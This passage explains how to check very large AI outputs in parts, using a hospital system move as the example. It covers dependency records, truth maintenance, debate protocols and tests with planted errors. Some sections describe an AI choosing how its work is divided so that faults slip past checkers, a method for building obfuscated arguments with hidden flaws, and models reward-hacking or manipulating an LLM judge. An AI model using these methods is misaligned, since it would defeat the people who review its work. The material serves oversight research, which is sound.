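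Here the judgments on the appendix and the appointments hold up, but the recheck of the records shows that the nurses' entries from the last evening were never copied into the plan. The supervisor withdraws the pass on P and looks up which verdicts relied on that pass. The table adds two more verdicts to the example.

| Fixed verdict | What it relied on | After the pass on P is withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
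| "If P, then Q": pass | The scheduling section | Stands |
| Appendix: fail | P together with "if P, then Q" | Judged again, and passes |
| "The old system can be shut down on Saturday": pass | P | Judged again, and fails |
| "Allergy warnings will work on the first morning": pass | Either P or the pharmacy's own allergy list | Stands |

The allergy verdict still holds because the new system also imports a complete list from the pharmacy. A supervisor who discarded every verdict that mentioned P would have lost a sound one.

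### What the dependency record must hold

A *dependency record* is a list of which verdicts each verdict relied on. A bare list is not enough for the allergy verdict, because "P, pharmacy list" could mean that the checker needed both or that either would do. For each verdict, the record should hold:

- the exact claim and the version of the text that the checker judged
- the evidence that the checker read
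- the earlier verdicts it relied on, grouped into sets that are each sufficient alone
- the verdict that the checker would have given if no earlier verdict had been fixed

An AI system may revise a section after someone has passed it. If the verdict records which version was checked, software can flag the old verdict for reopening even if nobody has noticed a conflict.

### Truth maintenance systems

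Computer scientists have worked on this problem by building *truth maintenance systems*, programs that store the reasons for each conclusion so that they can withdraw it when the reasons fail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, the systems Jon Doyle developed in 1979 were important in establishing the study of how beliefs should change.

Those early systems marked every statement as believed or not believed and kept the believed ones consistent. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) instead labelled each statement with the sets of assumptions sufficient to derive it. The allergy verdict would have two such sets, {P} and {pharmacy list}. Withdrawing P removes the first and leaves the second.

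When a set of assumptions leads to a contradiction, the system stores that set as a "nogood", a combination to avoid in future. In one of de Kleer's examples, assumption A gives b, assumption C gives d, and A and C together give e. When b and d then turn out to be incompatible, A and C cannot both hold, so the system withdraws e, which depended on both. It keeps b under assumption A and d under assumption C.

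De Kleer also explains why a program should not just undo its latest choice when it reaches a contradiction. In a small puzzle with three two-way choices, trying every combination took 24 computationally demanding calculations. Undoing the latest choice each time took 14, and eight of those were easy to avoid, partly because the latest choice often had nothing to do with the contradiction. A scheme with fixed verdicts has a similar flaw when it treats the latest verdict as the wrong one just because it came last.

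De Kleer had earlier used recorded assumptions to find faults in electronic circuits. His program assumed that every component worked, predicted the measurements and treated any mismatch as evidence of a fault among the components behind that prediction. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (De Kleer and Williams, 1987) extended the approach to circuits with several broken parts. The best next measurement reveals the most about the assumptions still in doubt, and the same principle applies to choosing which verdict to recheck.

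### Repairing an agent's memory

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, tested this kind of repair on AI agents. A false memory, such as a corrupted customer preference, can change an agent's plan, its use of a tool, its answer and the new memories it writes. Deleting the false memory leaves all of those in place. The researchers' method repairs them in five steps:

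1. Build a graph from the agent's log, linking each step to the memories, claims and tool results it used.
2. Follow the links forward from the faulty memory. A step that merely came later does not count as affected.
3. Keep any affected conclusion that also cites an unaffected source. Affected conclusions can't vouch for one another.
4. Delete the faulty memory, and set aside memories that were derived from it and have no other support.
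5. Redo only the affected steps that the final answer needs, in their original order.

The main test used GPT-4o on 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support. The researchers repeated the last request with the repaired memory to see whether the failure came back. Multiplying the two results gives the share of all cases that a method corrected and that stayed correct.

| Repair | Answer corrected | Corrected answers that failed again | Corrected and stayed correct | Model calls per case |
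|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 4.0 |
| Have a language model plan the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 9.8 |
| Follow the links, redo what the answer needs | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 5.7 |
| Follow the links, redo every step possible | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 24.0 |

Following the links corrected the most answers and took a modest number of calls, but its corrections didn't last as well as those planned by a language model. Failures came back most often when the faulty memory was out of date, returning in 78.1% of those corrected cases. Redoing every possible step made corrections last much better but took about four times as many calls. An organiser may therefore want to re-examine more than the dependency record lists when a verdict supports much of the output.

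The test for other support was lenient because one unaffected source was enough to keep a conclusion, even if that source supported only part of it. Of 143 memories that might have needed removing, 141 passed. Without the test, the method corrected slightly more answers (88.0%) but lost 1.4% of the sound memories. Grouping reasons into sets that are each sufficient to support a conclusion, as de Kleer did, would make the test stricter.

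In a second test of 50 cases, most with several faulty memories, the method corrected 68.0% of answers, compared with 54.0% for the next best method.

Wang and colleagues gave every method a list of the faulty memories, so the study tests only the last step of reopening. The agents could also ignore a memory, whereas a checker can't ignore a fixed verdict. The method depends on a complete and accurate log, since a missing link lets an error survive and a false link causes unnecessary work. It also can't undo effects outside the agent's records. If the hospital has already shut down the old system, correcting the verdict won't restore the nurses' entries.

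### Choosing what to withdraw

A large output may contain many conflicts, and some verdicts may belong to several of them. He et al., who find conflicts by repeatedly halving a set of claims, also studied which claims to remove. They look for the smallest repair, meaning the fewest claims that can be removed to make the rest consistent. A repair must remove at least one claim from every conflict.

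Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on every large case. There are more than two million ways to choose five verdicts out of 50, and the number of separate conflicts can also grow exponentially.

He and colleagues use a shortcut that repeatedly removes the claim involved in the most remaining conflicts. Applied to verdicts, this can withdraw more than necessary. Suppose verdict X is in four of six conflicts, while Y and Z are in three each and together cover all six. If X shares two conflicts with Y and two with Z, the shortcut withdraws X first and then still has to withdraw both Y and Z, even though withdrawing only Y and Z would have been enough.

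Asking a language model to resolve every contradiction in one call can make it discard many more claims unnecessarily than working step by step. He et al. gave models sets of about 28 claims based on Wikipedia edits, with two to six contradictions in each set. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to pick out the largest consistent set in one call, it kept only 61.7% of the claims it should have kept, compared with 95.7% using the step-by-step method. On another dataset with simpler conflicts, Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better in one call (98.4% against 95.8%).

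A repair that makes as few changes as possible can leave the false claim in place. In the hospital plan, withdrawing any one of the three original verdicts restores consistency, but only withdrawing the pass on P removes the mistake. The smallest repair can even delete a correct claim and keep the error. If three sections copied the wrong switch date from an old draft and one section has the right date, the smallest repair deletes the right date, because that takes one deletion instead of three.

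The scores in the study don't measure whether a method keeps the true claim when two claims contradict each other. He and colleagues compared each result with whichever of the smallest repairs it matched best, so a method could keep the false claim and still get a full score. They warn that consistency is not the same as truth, and that automatic removal may suppress valid minority evidence.

They also suggest weighting each claim by its reliability, so that the repair tends to remove unreliable claims. Suppose verdict A conflicts with B and, separately, with C. A has a 2% chance of being wrong, and B and C each have a 20% chance, all independent. The smallest repair is to withdraw A. But the chance that only A is wrong is 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 1.3%, while the chance that B and C are both wrong and A is right is 0.98 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 3.9%. Given the conflicts, the chance that A is right and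 B and C should be withdrawn is about two-thirds.

This only works if the errors are independent. The three copied dates in the hospital plan have one source, so they should count as a single claim.

### Errors that cause no conflict

Many wrong verdicts never cause a visible conflict. A false pass on the hospital's backup schedule may go unnoticed if no other section mentions backups. Comparing verdicts two at a time can miss a conflict in a loop of checks, because every pair can agree even when the verdicts can't all be right. A verdict can also be right at first and become wrong when the facts change.

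Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, studied whether AI agents would discover such a change. Each agent inherited six short memories and could look up the source records behind two of them. One memory was a warning that a targeted discount had hurt customer retention and must not be used again. In some runs, a later record withdrew the warning, but it remained in the agent's memory. The agent then had to respond to a competitor's price cut, which made the discount tempting.

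In the main run, which used six models, agents looked up the source of the warning 20.1% of the time. When the researcher replaced the warning with neutral text, the agents looked up the same memory 66.9% of the time. Agents seem to check less when a statement reads as settled.

After a later record withdrew the warning, 77.3% of decisions still followed the old memory. All 32 agents that looked up the later record followed the new information. Keeping the limit at two lookups but using one of them on that record raised the share of up-to-date decisions from 34 in 150 to 145 in 150. However, the researcher knew which record mattered, and an organiser usually won't know that.

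Nakayashiki tried several ways to help agents choose for themselves:

- **A larger budget.** Agents looked up the source of the warning in 17.0% of runs with two lookups, 41.7% with three and 88.7% with four.
- **Dates.** Showing the date of the latest source record beside each memory did not clearly help. Several records had changed, and the dates did not show which change mattered.
- **A rule about limits.** One sentence told agents to prefer memories that restrict one of the options under consideration. With two lookups, up-to-date decisions rose from 16 in 150 to 150 in 150.
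- **A rule about age.** Telling agents to prefer the oldest memories changed nothing.

In the test of the rule about limits, the outdated warning was about the tempting option, and only three of the six memories stated a limit. If there were dozens of restrictions, an agent could follow the rule and still miss the outdated one.

Unlike fixed verdicts, these memories could be checked and rejected, but most agents never checked them. A rule against questioning earlier verdicts would give a checker even less reason to look. The organiser therefore needs to schedule some rechecks without waiting for a conflict. A small number of random rechecks will find little. If two of 100 fixed verdicts are wrong, a random ten will include a wrong one only 19% of the time. It makes sense to use some of the rechecks on verdicts that block or force a major decision, and on those that support many others.

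### Reading the assembled output

A *whole-output check* reviews the assembled output without treating the local verdicts as final. *Stellar Colosseum*, a system from Google Research for writing long proofs, includes one. The system divides a proof into sections and records which other sections each one may use. A local reviewer checks each section against its task and the sections it depends on. Later sections can build on a section that passes, and the system rewrites one that fails without restarting unrelated work.

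A global verifier then reads the original problem and the proof from beginning to end. It also receives the local reviews and is told that a favourable local verdict is not a proof. One of its tasks is to look for claims that the finished proof uses as if they were established, even though a local reviewer attacked them or accepted them only under a condition.

Several verifiers read the proof independently, and the system combines their reports. If one verifier finds a specific fatal defect, the system rejects the proof, no matter how many others accept it. For an error that crosses sections, the report identifies both the section that supplied the claim and the section that used it. A supervisor needs this information to begin reopening verdicts. The system then revises the affected sections or the outline and checks the whole proof again. If the basic strategy has failed, it looks for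 a new one.

Using Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system solved 54.0% of 300 research-level problems, compared with 30.3% for the model alone. This compares the whole system with the model alone, so it does not show how much the global verifier contributed.

Another result suggests that a system's own verifier shouldn't make the final decision. Each problem had two proofs, one from Gemini 3.1 Pro and one from Gemini 3.7 Flash. Choosing between them with Gemini 3.1 Pro's internal verifier gave 64.7% correct proofs, compared with 71.0% when choosing with eight critiques from Gemini 3.7 Flash.

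For the hospital plan, the whole-output checker should also receive the parts that failed, including any the AI system has since deleted. The checker also needs some guidance on where to look, because hundreds of pages can overload a reader, which is why the organiser divided the work. A short list of forced verdicts, conditional passes and heavily used claims would help, as long as the checker still reads the rest.

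### The costs of reopening

Reopening an early verdict can mean rechecking every verdict that depends on it, and in the earlier branching example, 39 verdicts depended on the one at the top. Checkers can save effort by working down one level at a time and stopping wherever a verdict comes out the same as before. If the carry-over rate *t* is 0.5, they recheck three verdicts on the first level and change 1.5 of them on average. They then recheck an average of 4.5 verdicts on the next level and 6.75 on the last, for a total of about 14 instead of 39.

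A recheck can also overturn a sound verdict. Suppose it catches 80% of wrong verdicts but also rejects 5% of right ones.

| Reason for the recheck | Chance that the verdict was wrong | Share of overturned verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, with no sign of trouble | 2% | 75% |
| Conflict among three equally doubtful verdicts | 33% | 11% |

Most reversals after a routine recheck would be mistakes, because most of the verdicts were right to begin with. When a recheck rejects a verdict, the organiser should therefore mark the verdict as pending and get another opinion. If a second independent recheck also rejects the verdict, the chance that it was right falls from 75% to 16%.

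One person should decide which verdict to withdraw. Otherwise several checkers may each withdraw a verdict to fix the same conflict, as Heng's agents did with their links.

Revision can also go on indefinitely. A checker may reopen the records verdict because of the appendix, and another may then reopen the appendix verdict because of the records. If each reopening leads to another with probability 0.5, one conflict causes two reopenings on average, but at 0.9 it causes ten. Storing combinations that have already failed, as de Kleer's system does, keeps checkers from returning to them. The organiser can require new evidence before anyone reopens a verdict a second time. If a conflict remains after a set number of rounds, the verdicts involved should stay pending and the final decision should list them as unresolved.

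## When the AI under review chooses how its work is divided

When an output is very large, an organiser may want to let the AI system that wrote it also propose how to divide it for checking, because the system can list its claims and show how they fit together much faster than a person could. But this gives the system some control over which errors the checkers miss.

The earlier formulas treat a missed fault as an accident. Suppose there are ten ways to split a faulty plan, and with each split the fault has an independent 10% chance of getting past the checkers. If the organiser picks a split at random, the fault gets through 10% of the time. If the AI picks the split and can predict how the checkers will react, it succeeds whenever at least one of the ten splits lets the fault through. The chance of that is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, even though the checkers are just as careful as before.

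If developers reward the AI when its work passes review, training will favour ways of dividing the work that lead to approval, including some that hide faults, even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Whoever sets the order in which verdicts are fixed can influence the result in a similar way, but whoever chooses the parts also decides what each checker judges.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

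*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which a dishonest debater makes a long argument for a false conclusion. Both debaters know that the argument contains a fatal flaw, but neither knows where the flaw is.

A simple example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number designed to be very hard to factor. A quick test shows that the number is not prime. A debater who wants to argue that it is prime can pick a number X and make two claims: RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X, and it has none above X. At least one claim must be false, but an opponent who could reliably identify a false claim could factor the number.

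Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because searching for factors looks so much harder than running the test. They also give a method for less obvious cases. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The claim should also sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then asserts that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends both assertions in the same way.

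A version in formal logic shows why this works. Suppose F is false, and A is a claim with a 50% chance of being true. The debater asserts "A" and "if A, then F", which together imply F. The second assertion is false if A is true, and the first is false if A is false. Exactly one of them is therefore false, with a 50% chance for each. The debater can split both again, using a new uncertain claim each time.

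| Rounds of splitting | Claims | False claims | Chance that a given claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 32 | 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 | 0.1% |

Rejecting an argument for one weak step, as Ought did with its claim trees, doesn't help when no step looks weak.

### Debates between people

Barnes and Christiano found the problem while testing debate with human debaters and judges. The debaters argued for different answers to physics problems. To qualify, judges had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debate problems would be hard for them. Each debater supported an answer with smaller claims, and the debate then moved to one of the disputed claims.

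The researchers had already changed the rules to block other tricks. For example, some debaters made vague statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. One remedy was to put questions about the statement to a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point. None of the new rules stopped obfuscated arguments. As far as the researchers could tell, a debater could build one for every physics problem they had been studying.

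Honest arguments could look much the same. In two honest examples, the debaters had made about 30 claims each time with less than half of the argument written out. Where the claims became simple enough to judge, the two sides' confidence in them never differed by more than about 100% versus 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable.

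In both kinds of debate, one side presents a long argument and the other insists that it contains a mistake somewhere. Every step the judge examines is correct if the argument is honest, and almost every step is correct if it is obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust a large argument only if it is still small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws would not undermine it.

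They support this with examples, not a success rate, and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The debates show that people can build such arguments, but not how often an AI system would do so in ordinary work.

### What happens when every step passes

Suppose the old computer system holds 48,000 appointments for the hospital's 64 clinics, but only 47,999 appear in a trial run of the new one. The two systems group appointments differently, so staff can compare only the overall totals. They know one appointment is missing but not which clinic it belongs to.

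The AI system divides Q ("no appointment is lost") into 64 claims, one for each clinic. With no other evidence, each claim has a 63 in 64 (98.4%) chance of being true. Fully checking a claim means comparing that clinic's records by hand, so the checkers look at a few entries and pass every claim.

Each pass is about as reliable as a verdict from a checker that errs 2% of the time. If 64 such checkers erred independently, there would be a fair chance that all of them were right. Here there is no such chance, because each pass is unlikely to be wrong but one of the 64 certainly is. A pass-or-fail record leaves out the small doubt about each pass.

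The 64 passes together imply Q, so once they are fixed, a later checker has to reject the comparison of totals, which is the only sign that an appointment is missing. If the organiser fixes the comparison first, the checker of the last clinic has to fail that clinic after the other 63 have passed, which blames the wrong clinic 63 times out of 64.

Carefully checking ten of the clinics finds the loss only 16% of the time, and a 90% chance of finding it requires checking 58. The 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the same difficulty more generally: if one answer is wrong and neither side knows which, the opponent may have to check every step, so dividing the work saves nothing.

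The post also describes a possible remedy, in which the opponent gives the AI related problems that the opponent already knows how to solve. The hospital could delete an appointment from a test copy and ask the AI to find the deletion. If the AI can't, the hospital has little reason to trust its assurance about the real copy. The approach works for only some kinds of problem.

### Giving probabilities instead of verdicts

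In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) describe a form of debate they developed with Georgios Piliouras to deal with obfuscated arguments. One AI, the *prover*, divides the claim into pieces, and the other, the *estimator*, estimates how likely each piece is to be true.

1. The prover answers the main question, and the estimator gives a probability for the answer.
2. The prover divides the claim into subclaims.
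3. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability.
4. The prover picks one subclaim and says that its probability is too high, too low or about right.
5. The chosen subclaim becomes the new claim to divide. This continues until the claim is simple enough for a human to judge.

In each round, the judge compares the estimator's probability for the current claim with its probabilities for the subclaims. If the probabilities are inconsistent and the prover correctly named the direction of the error, the prover gains points and the estimator loses them. The prover loses points for a wrong challenge. In the last round, the human judges the remaining claim directly.

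An estimator that gives false probabilities must eventually either contradict itself by returning to the truth or disagree with the human. The stakes rise each round, so an honest prover gains more when this happens than it lost in earlier rounds.

The estimator can protect itself without finding the flaw. In the clinic example, it can give Q a probability of zero and each clinic 98.4%, since exactly one clinic has lost an appointment. Suppose the prover picks a clinic and says that 98.4% is too low. In the current version of the protocol, the prover's score in the last round is the truth (1 or 0) minus the estimate:

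| Was the claim about the clinic true? | Chance | Prover's score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 63/64 | +1/64 |
| No | 1/64 | −63/64 |

The average is zero, and it is also zero if the prover says "too high". A prover that doesn't know where the flaw is therefore gains nothing from a challenge. It also earns nothing for its original answer, because the rules reward it for agreeing with the estimator's opening probability for Q. A fixed pass would set each clinic's probability to 100% and remove the doubt this defence depends on.

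In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove that an honest prover with a suitable argument can always secure a minimum average score. They also prove that, against a dishonest prover, some estimator can keep the average score below that minimum while using only moderately more computation than the prover.

The proof shows that this estimator exists but gives no practical way to build it, because the construction uses the correct answers to the subclaims. Training would have to find the estimator another way. The proof's limit on the estimator's work grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim, so the prover would have to divide the 64 clinics in several small steps.

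The two AIs also need to know the same things. When a reader asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't, Irving replied that the protocol assumes two similar models. A stronger prover could steer the debate in ways the estimator can't counter.

### Stable and delicate arguments

An honest prover can be sure of its minimum score only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that the conclusion does not turn on tiny changes in the probabilities of the subclaims. Suppose each subclaim has at most a small chance ε of being wrong. The argument is stable to degree ρ if the chance that the conclusion is wrong is never more than

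ρ × ε

An argument with a low ρ is robust. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. With 90 studies, 60 are in favour, and at least 15 of those would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear. On average, 60 × ε of them are wrong, so 15 or more are wrong at most (60 × ε) / 15 = 4 × ε of the time, and ρ is 4.

| Conclusion | ρ | Greatest chance that it is wrong if ε is 1% |
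|---|---|---|
| Most studies support the drug (60 of 90 do) | 4 | 4% |
| Most studies support the drug (50 of 99 do) | 50 | 50% |
| All 64 clinics kept their appointments | 64 | 64% |

These limits hold even if the errors have a common cause. The paper's earlier preprint had a mistake in its main theorem because it defined stability by the chance that a subclaim is true given the others. Three researchers who later joined the paper found the mistake and corrected it by using the overall chance that each subclaim is true.

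Stability also affects how much harm a fixed verdict can do. With 60 of 90 studies in favour, one false pass leaves the conclusion unchanged, so the carry-over rate *t* is zero for a single error. In the clinic example, one false pass makes the conclusion wrong, so *t* is 1.

The protocol resists obfuscation, but in doing so it rejects some correct arguments. If every clinic had kept its appointments but the estimator gave each one 98.4%, the prover might be unable to defend a true conclusion. Mathematical proofs can be just as sensitive to small errors, because one false step may invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a future protocol could require Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for the rest.

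Brown-Cohen and Irving explain that an argument with enough independent evidence can always be put in a stable form. They leave open how often such evidence exists and whether a human judge can tell that it is independent.

### Barnes's objection

In a comment on the 2025 post, Beth Barnes praised the technical work but argued that it should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. A judge could avoid being fooled by rejecting any argument that might be obfuscated, but Barnes and Christiano had asked how a judge could accept honest arguments that look the same. Barnes did not think the protocol solved their examples. She also pointed out that the stability requirement excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate.

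Irving agreed with the main comment and hoped for more experiments with people, as well as datasets designed to test for obfuscation. Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, questioned whether the result should change people's views so little. Many people who know about the problem may have thought that obfuscation lets false arguments win, so it would be new to them if it only prevents some true ones from winning.

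Pfau suggested measuring how often debaters can find stable arguments. In one proposed test, the debaters see a textbook proof that the judge cannot see, and they argue about whether it uses a particular theorem. Barnes thought it was easy to think of true claims that have no short, stable argument, but said they might be rare in practice. The human debaters might also have done better by relying more on independent evidence.

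Barnes's objection is strong for large outputs, because a codebase or a hospital plan often works only if many separate steps all work. A scheme that rejects every such output would be safe but of little use. Some conclusions, however, have independent support. For example, a full rehearsal of the hospital move could test, without relying on the 64 separate claims, whether appointments survive the move.

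### Training models to play

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the prover and the estimator. The models answered multiple-choice questions about passages that were often several thousand words long. Guan and Hou mostly used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, but also tried versions with 3 billion and 8 billion.

The estimator trained after every batch of debates to bring its probabilities closer to the truth, and the prover trained after every fifth batch to earn a higher score. Stronger language models replaced the human judge.

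Neither role clearly improved. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the error in its probabilities kept fluctuating. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, every estimate was close to 50%, which gives almost no information about whether a claim is true. The prover's average score stayed near zero or below, and its subclaims drifted away from the claim they were meant to support.

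Guan and Hou describe this as a collapse into uninformative strategies and attribute it to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and how models learn. But the smallest prover barely changed from its starting point, so it may have failed to learn the game. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The models were small, the debates had few levels, and the 8-billion-parameter version took four days to train for 120 rounds. Guan and Hou did not plant hidden flaws or measure obfuscation, and they say the results do not refute the protocol.

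A simpler form of debate has worked better. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton, 2026) describes training at Google DeepMind in which one model solved a mathematics problem, another criticised the solution and an LLM judge chose between them. Without the critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy rose briefly, then fell. With the critic, accuracy peaked at a higher level and stayed there. Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers.

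The critic also tried to manipulate the judge, using bold type, capital letters and claims of a "catastrophic" flaw. In early runs that let the critic write at any length, the solver's accuracy collapsed. The experiment didn't divide the solutions into subclaims for separate debate, so it doesn't test protection against obfuscated arguments.

### Limiting how much can depend on one claim

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, replace the estimator's probabilities with a direct test of the argument's structure:

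1. The prover divides the claim into subclaims and commits to an answer for each.
2. A challenger calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. The measure is mathematically equivalent to ρ. If it is above an agreed limit, the prover loses.
3. Otherwise, the challenger picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more to the conclusion.
4. The prover divides that subclaim in turn, and after a set number of levels a human judges the last one.

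The challenger never has to know which answer is false. In the drug example, if most studies do not really support the drug, at least 15 of the 60 favourable ones must be wrong. A random choice among the 60 finds a wrong one at least a quarter of the time. Over d levels, the chance of catching a false conclusion is at least

1 / ρᵈ

With ρ at 4 and two levels, a single run has a 1 in 16 chance of catching the error, so 47 separate runs give a 95% chance of catching it. If each claim has 99 subclaims, a complete search would cover 9,801 claims at the bottom level.

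This guarantee holds for every question, whereas the one for prover-estimator debate holds on average over many questions. Honest play is also each side's best strategy whatever the other side does. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's best strategy depends on the prover's, which makes training harder.

Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it learns about human judgment only by asking for one judgment at a time. Any such method needs a number of judgments roughly proportional to ρᵈ to check reliably. For the 64 clinics, that is no better than checking nearly all of them.

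The proofs assume that everyone agrees in advance on how the answers to the subclaims determine the conclusion, and that the human's judgments at the bottom level are correct. They also assume that an honest prover can answer every subclaim and find a division with a low ρ. The paper contains no experiments with trained models.

The same limit appears when there is only one AI. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show how a checker can verify a long calculation with a few spot checks if a small share of wrong answers would not change the result. They cite an earlier proof that no such method works for every calculation, because when a result depends on every answer, the checker may have to verify them all. They suggest making tasks more robust by rewording questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer, although this helps less when the people share a blind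 spot.

An organiser can use the sensitivity test without running a debate. Before fixing any passes, the organiser asks how many of them would have to be wrong to change the conclusion. If one would be enough, as with the clinics, the passes should stay pending until checkers have examined every part thoroughly or found independent evidence for the conclusion. The organiser can also ask someone else to divide the output once it is finished, so that the AI can't choose a division that hides its mistakes.

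## Testing a checking scheme with planted errors

No published study appears to test overlapping checks, fixed verdicts and varied order together. In the missing comparison, the same checkers would review the same outputs at the same cost, and only what they may do with earlier verdicts would change. A team can run this comparison on its own material using *planted errors*, which are known mistakes put into an output or a stored verdict to measure how a scheme responds.

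The nearest work, *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), calculates how many errors remain among results that pass a check before later steps reuse them. Suppose each attempt has a 60% chance of giving a right result that passes and a 3% chance of giving a wrong one that passes. Then 3/63, or 4.8%, of accepted results are wrong, and retrying after each rejection doesn't change that share. The calculation starts from a correct input, so it doesn't cover what happens after a wrong result gets through.

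### Five arms at equal cost

The test compares five arms. The first four use the same parts, overlaps and checkers.

| Arm | What checkers do with earlier verdicts |
|---|---|
| Independent checks | Never see them |
| Hints | See them and may disagree |
| Fixed verdicts | Must accept them |
| Fixed verdicts with reopening | Must accept them, but may report a conflict that leads to a recheck |
| Whole output | One call judges every part, with no earlier verdicts |

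The reopening arm will often use the most compute, so the team can run it first and give the other arms the same total budget. The extra budget might go to more votes in the independent arm and longer reasoning in the whole-output call. A limit on answer length can keep the arms from using equal amounts in practice, as may have happened in Akinwande and colleagues' equal-budget test.

### What to plant

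The team prepares two versions of each output, one sound and one with a single error in an early section. In the hospital plan, the faulty version could leave the nurses' last-evening entries out of the copying schedule. The team then runs each version through the scheme three times.

| Early section | Checker gives the verdict | Team inserts the right verdict | Team inserts the wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
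| Sound | Ordinary use | Pass | Fail |
| Faulty | Ordinary use | Fail | Pass |

The last two columns use identical text, so comparing them isolates the effect of the verdict. The first column shows how the scheme would perform in practice, where the first checker might catch the planted error. Judging the arms only on planted errors would exaggerate the harm of fixing verdicts.

The inserted verdict should look like any other entry in the record. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) uses a similar method to test AI agents. It introduces faults at the points where an agent calls tools or checks, leaving the agent's own logic unchanged. One of these faults overrides the verdict of a guardrail, an automatic safety check.

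Some planted errors should affect many later parts and others only a few. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran six arrangements of language-model agents with and without misleading information. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points when every agent that read the shared input received the misleading information, but by only about 2 to 4 points when one agent did. Some planted errors should also be omissions. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that omissions were the hardest reasoning errors to detect for people and for the six models it tested.

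Each run needs several random orders. The team should place an inserted verdict before the parts that rely on it and shuffle the rest. In ordinary runs, the team can shuffle everything, including the list of questions in the whole-output call, because reordering a batch can by itself change an LLM's judgments.

### What to measure

| Measurement | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Own error rate (*e*) | Share of verdicts that are wrong when all their premises are right |
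| Carry-over rate (*t*) | Share of verdicts that are wrong when at least one premise is wrong |
| Wrong verdicts per planted error | The inserted mistake, plus the extra wrong verdicts it causes |
| Order-dependence | Chance that two random orders give a part different final verdicts |
| Recovery | Share of inserted mistakes that the scheme corrects by the end |
| Final false-pass rate | Share of faulty outputs that the scheme approves in ordinary use |
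| Final false-alarm rate | Share of sound outputs that the scheme rejects in ordinary use |

Suppose four later parts rely directly on the early section in each of 100 faulty outputs, and nothing else relies on it. With the right verdict inserted, checkers get 8 of the 400 later verdicts wrong, so *e* is 2%. With the wrong verdict inserted, they get 208 wrong, so *t* is 52%. The 100 planted errors therefore caused 200 extra errors, an average of two each, or three wrong verdicts counting the planted error itself.

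The independent and whole-output arms never use the inserted verdict, so their comparable figure for recovery is the share of planted faults they catch in ordinary use.

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, used paired runs to measure something close to *t*. He changed one detail in an agent's first request to a tool, such as replacing London with Manchester, and compared the final answer with the same model's answer to the same task without the change. Across 1,085 pairs, the change raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5%. Of the 516 tasks that agents got right without the change, they got 55.4% wrong with it. These agents were producing answers, not checking them, and could repeat the request if they noticed the mistake.

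A team can also use its measured *e* and *t* to predict how far errors will spread in a longer output, then test the prediction. Yu and colleagues made similar predictions by measuring how each agent responded to errors and combining the results along the workflow. Their predictions ranked the conditions well, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.85, but a good ranking did not guarantee an accurate estimate of the effect's size.

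Measuring order-dependence requires a baseline because a model can change its answer even when nothing else has changed. In Gurram's study, two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini received different correctness labels on about 15% of tasks. If 20% of verdicts differ between orders and 15% differ between repeats of the same order, the order may account for only about five percentage points.

### Scoring a verdict that follows from a wrong premise

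In the hospital example, the appendix checker reasons correctly from an earlier false pass and rejects an accurate appendix. A single mark would either count this verdict as right, which hides the effect of the false pass, or count it as the checker's own mistake, which blames the checker for an earlier error. The team should give every verdict two marks, one for whether it is right about the output and one for whether it follows from the premises the checker had to accept.

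| Right about the output? | Follows from the premises? | Meaning when a premise is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Inherited error |
| No | No | New mistake by the checker |
| Yes | No | The checker resisted the wrong premise |
| Yes | Yes | The wrong premise did no harm to this verdict |

Both kinds of wrong verdict count towards *t*, not *e*, because a premise was wrong. A right verdict that contradicts its premises is a good result in the hints arm, but in the fixed arm it means the checker broke the rule that earlier verdicts are fixed. If this happens often, the fixed arm is effectively testing earlier verdicts as hints, as the hints arm already does.

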